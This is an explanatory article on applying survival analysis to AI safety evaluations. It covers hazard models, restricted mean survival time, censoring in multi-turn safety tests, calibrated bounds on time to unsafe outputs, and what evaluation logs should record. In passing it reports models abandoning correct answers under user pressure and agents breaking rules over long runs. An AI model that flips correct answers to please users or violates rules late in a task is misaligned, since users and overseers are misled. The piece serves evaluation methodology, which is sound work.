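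The study also fits a discrete-time hazard model, a regression that estimates how each condition changes the odds of claiming at a step among agents that haven't yet claimed. Telling an agent to act as a child multiplied the odds by 8.65 compared with telling it to act as an adult, and a senior persona multiplied them by 5.60. Requiring the agent to question itself before choosing raised the odds by 10%. Letting it see what other agents did made almost no difference. The large persona effects suggest that the hazard depends on both the model and its instructions, so an evaluator can't apply an estimate from one prompt to another.

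Statisticians call the average number of steps before a claim, which the study reports for each curve, the restricted mean survival time. If *U*(*t*) is the share of runs with no event by step *t*, and *L* is the limit, then

restricted mean = *U*(0) + *U*(1) + … + *U*(*L* − 1)

This measure distinguishes between agents that break a rule in the same share of runs but at different times. Suppose two agents each break a rule in 18% of 200-turn runs, the first always at turn 1 and the second always at turn 200. The first averages 164 clean turns and the second almost 200.

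Agents in the marshmallow study waited an average of 16.47 steps before claiming. The study also gives a median of about 17 steps for the agents that claimed, which is inconsistent with that average. The steps run from 0 to 19, so if the 82.4% of agents that waited count as 19, the others must have claimed after fewer than five steps on average. The median may include agents that never claimed. The rules allowed claiming, so the results show how to measure changing behaviour over time but aren't evidence about misconduct.

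*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses Kaplan-Meier curves to estimate how long conversations last before a reply scores below a safety threshold. It censors conversations that are still safe after ten turns. With extra safety training, failures came later or did not occur within the ten-turn limit. The curves can't show whether the training prevented a failure or only delayed it past turn ten.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied when nine models abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user. Their data contain 36,951 turns, with up to eight follow-up messages per conversation. Because turns from the same conversation are not independent, they clustered standard errors by conversation. Otherwise, the results would look more precise than they are.

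They found that sudden changes in the user's messages sharply raised the hazard, but that a large total amount of change was associated with a lower hazard. They suggest that models adapt. Selection could also explain this, since only conversations that survive many changes can accumulate a large total. The Cox model, the most common regression for survival data, assumes that a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn. This assumption failed for important measures of change in the conversation, and models in which factors stretch or shrink the time to failure had about half the prediction error. An evaluator who reports that one agent is "twice as risky" as another should first check whether that holds both early and late in a run.

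### Lower bounds on the time to an unsafe output

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that predicts, for each new prompt, how many answers a model should be able to produce before an unsafe one. The prediction comes with a statistical guarantee and is meant to hold for at least a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. The method counts repeated answers to the same prompt, not turns in a run.

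A prediction model estimates the number for each prompt. Davidov and colleagues then check the estimates on a separate set of prompts. Their sampling budget is too small to test every prompt thoroughly, so they randomly either sample each one up to a planned limit or skip it, and use inverse-probability weighting to make up for the skipped prompts. Finally, they choose the highest set of predictions for which the estimated share of failures is at most 10%.

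Davidov and colleagues can base each prompt's sampling limit on the prompt, but they must set it before seeing any answers. If they stopped sampling a prompt because its answers were starting to look dangerous, the censoring would depend on the outcome and the guarantee would fail. The prompts must also be drawn independently from the same source as future prompts, though answers to the same prompt can depend on one another in any way.

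The test used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with 99,442 sentence openings and about 30 million generated completions. An automatic classifier labeled each completion as toxic or not. The method came close to its 90% target at every budget tested, and larger budgets allowed higher bounds. A simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

Because the guarantee allows for dependence between answers, a similar method could in principle count the turns in an agent's run, with tasks replacing prompts. The 90% is an average over all prompts, however, so an evaluator can't select the prompts with the highest bounds and expect 90% of those bounds to hold. Even with a valid 90% bound, the violation may come sooner on one task in ten, which matters if the violation is serious. The bounds are also limited by how far the evaluator can sample, so a set of 50-turn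 runs could not support a bound of 500 turns.

### What a safety evaluation should record

To calculate the exposure, the rate in each part of a run and the cumulative incidence, an evaluator needs the turn at which each violation happened and the number of turns each run lasted. Readers can't calculate any of these from a report that gives only the share of unsafe runs. A violation happens at the turn in which the agent acted, which may be much earlier than the first visible consequence.

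The record should also include the reason each run ended. According to UK AISI's *inspect ai.event*, Inspect's log already shows whether an operator or a limit on messages, time, working time or tokens stopped a run, and can include the value of the limit. The evaluator should also distinguish submissions, refusals and crashes, and note why an operator intervened. If someone stops a run because the agent is about to do something dangerous, treating it as ordinary censoring would make the agent look safer than it is.

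Some test runs should be as long as the long runs in real use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for how long its coding agent worked without human intervention. The median was about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 45 minutes. A limit based on typical use would miss the runs in which an agent has the most time to go wrong.

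Ten clean runs of 500 turns contain the same 5,000 turns as 100 clean runs of 50, and they give the same upper limit of 26% for a 500-turn run, but they don't require any assumption about what happens after turn 50. They also cost more. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and earlier turns aren't summarized, the model would read about ten times as many tokens in the long runs as in the short ones. An evaluator who can't afford to run every one to 500 turns can choose a few at random to continue to full length.
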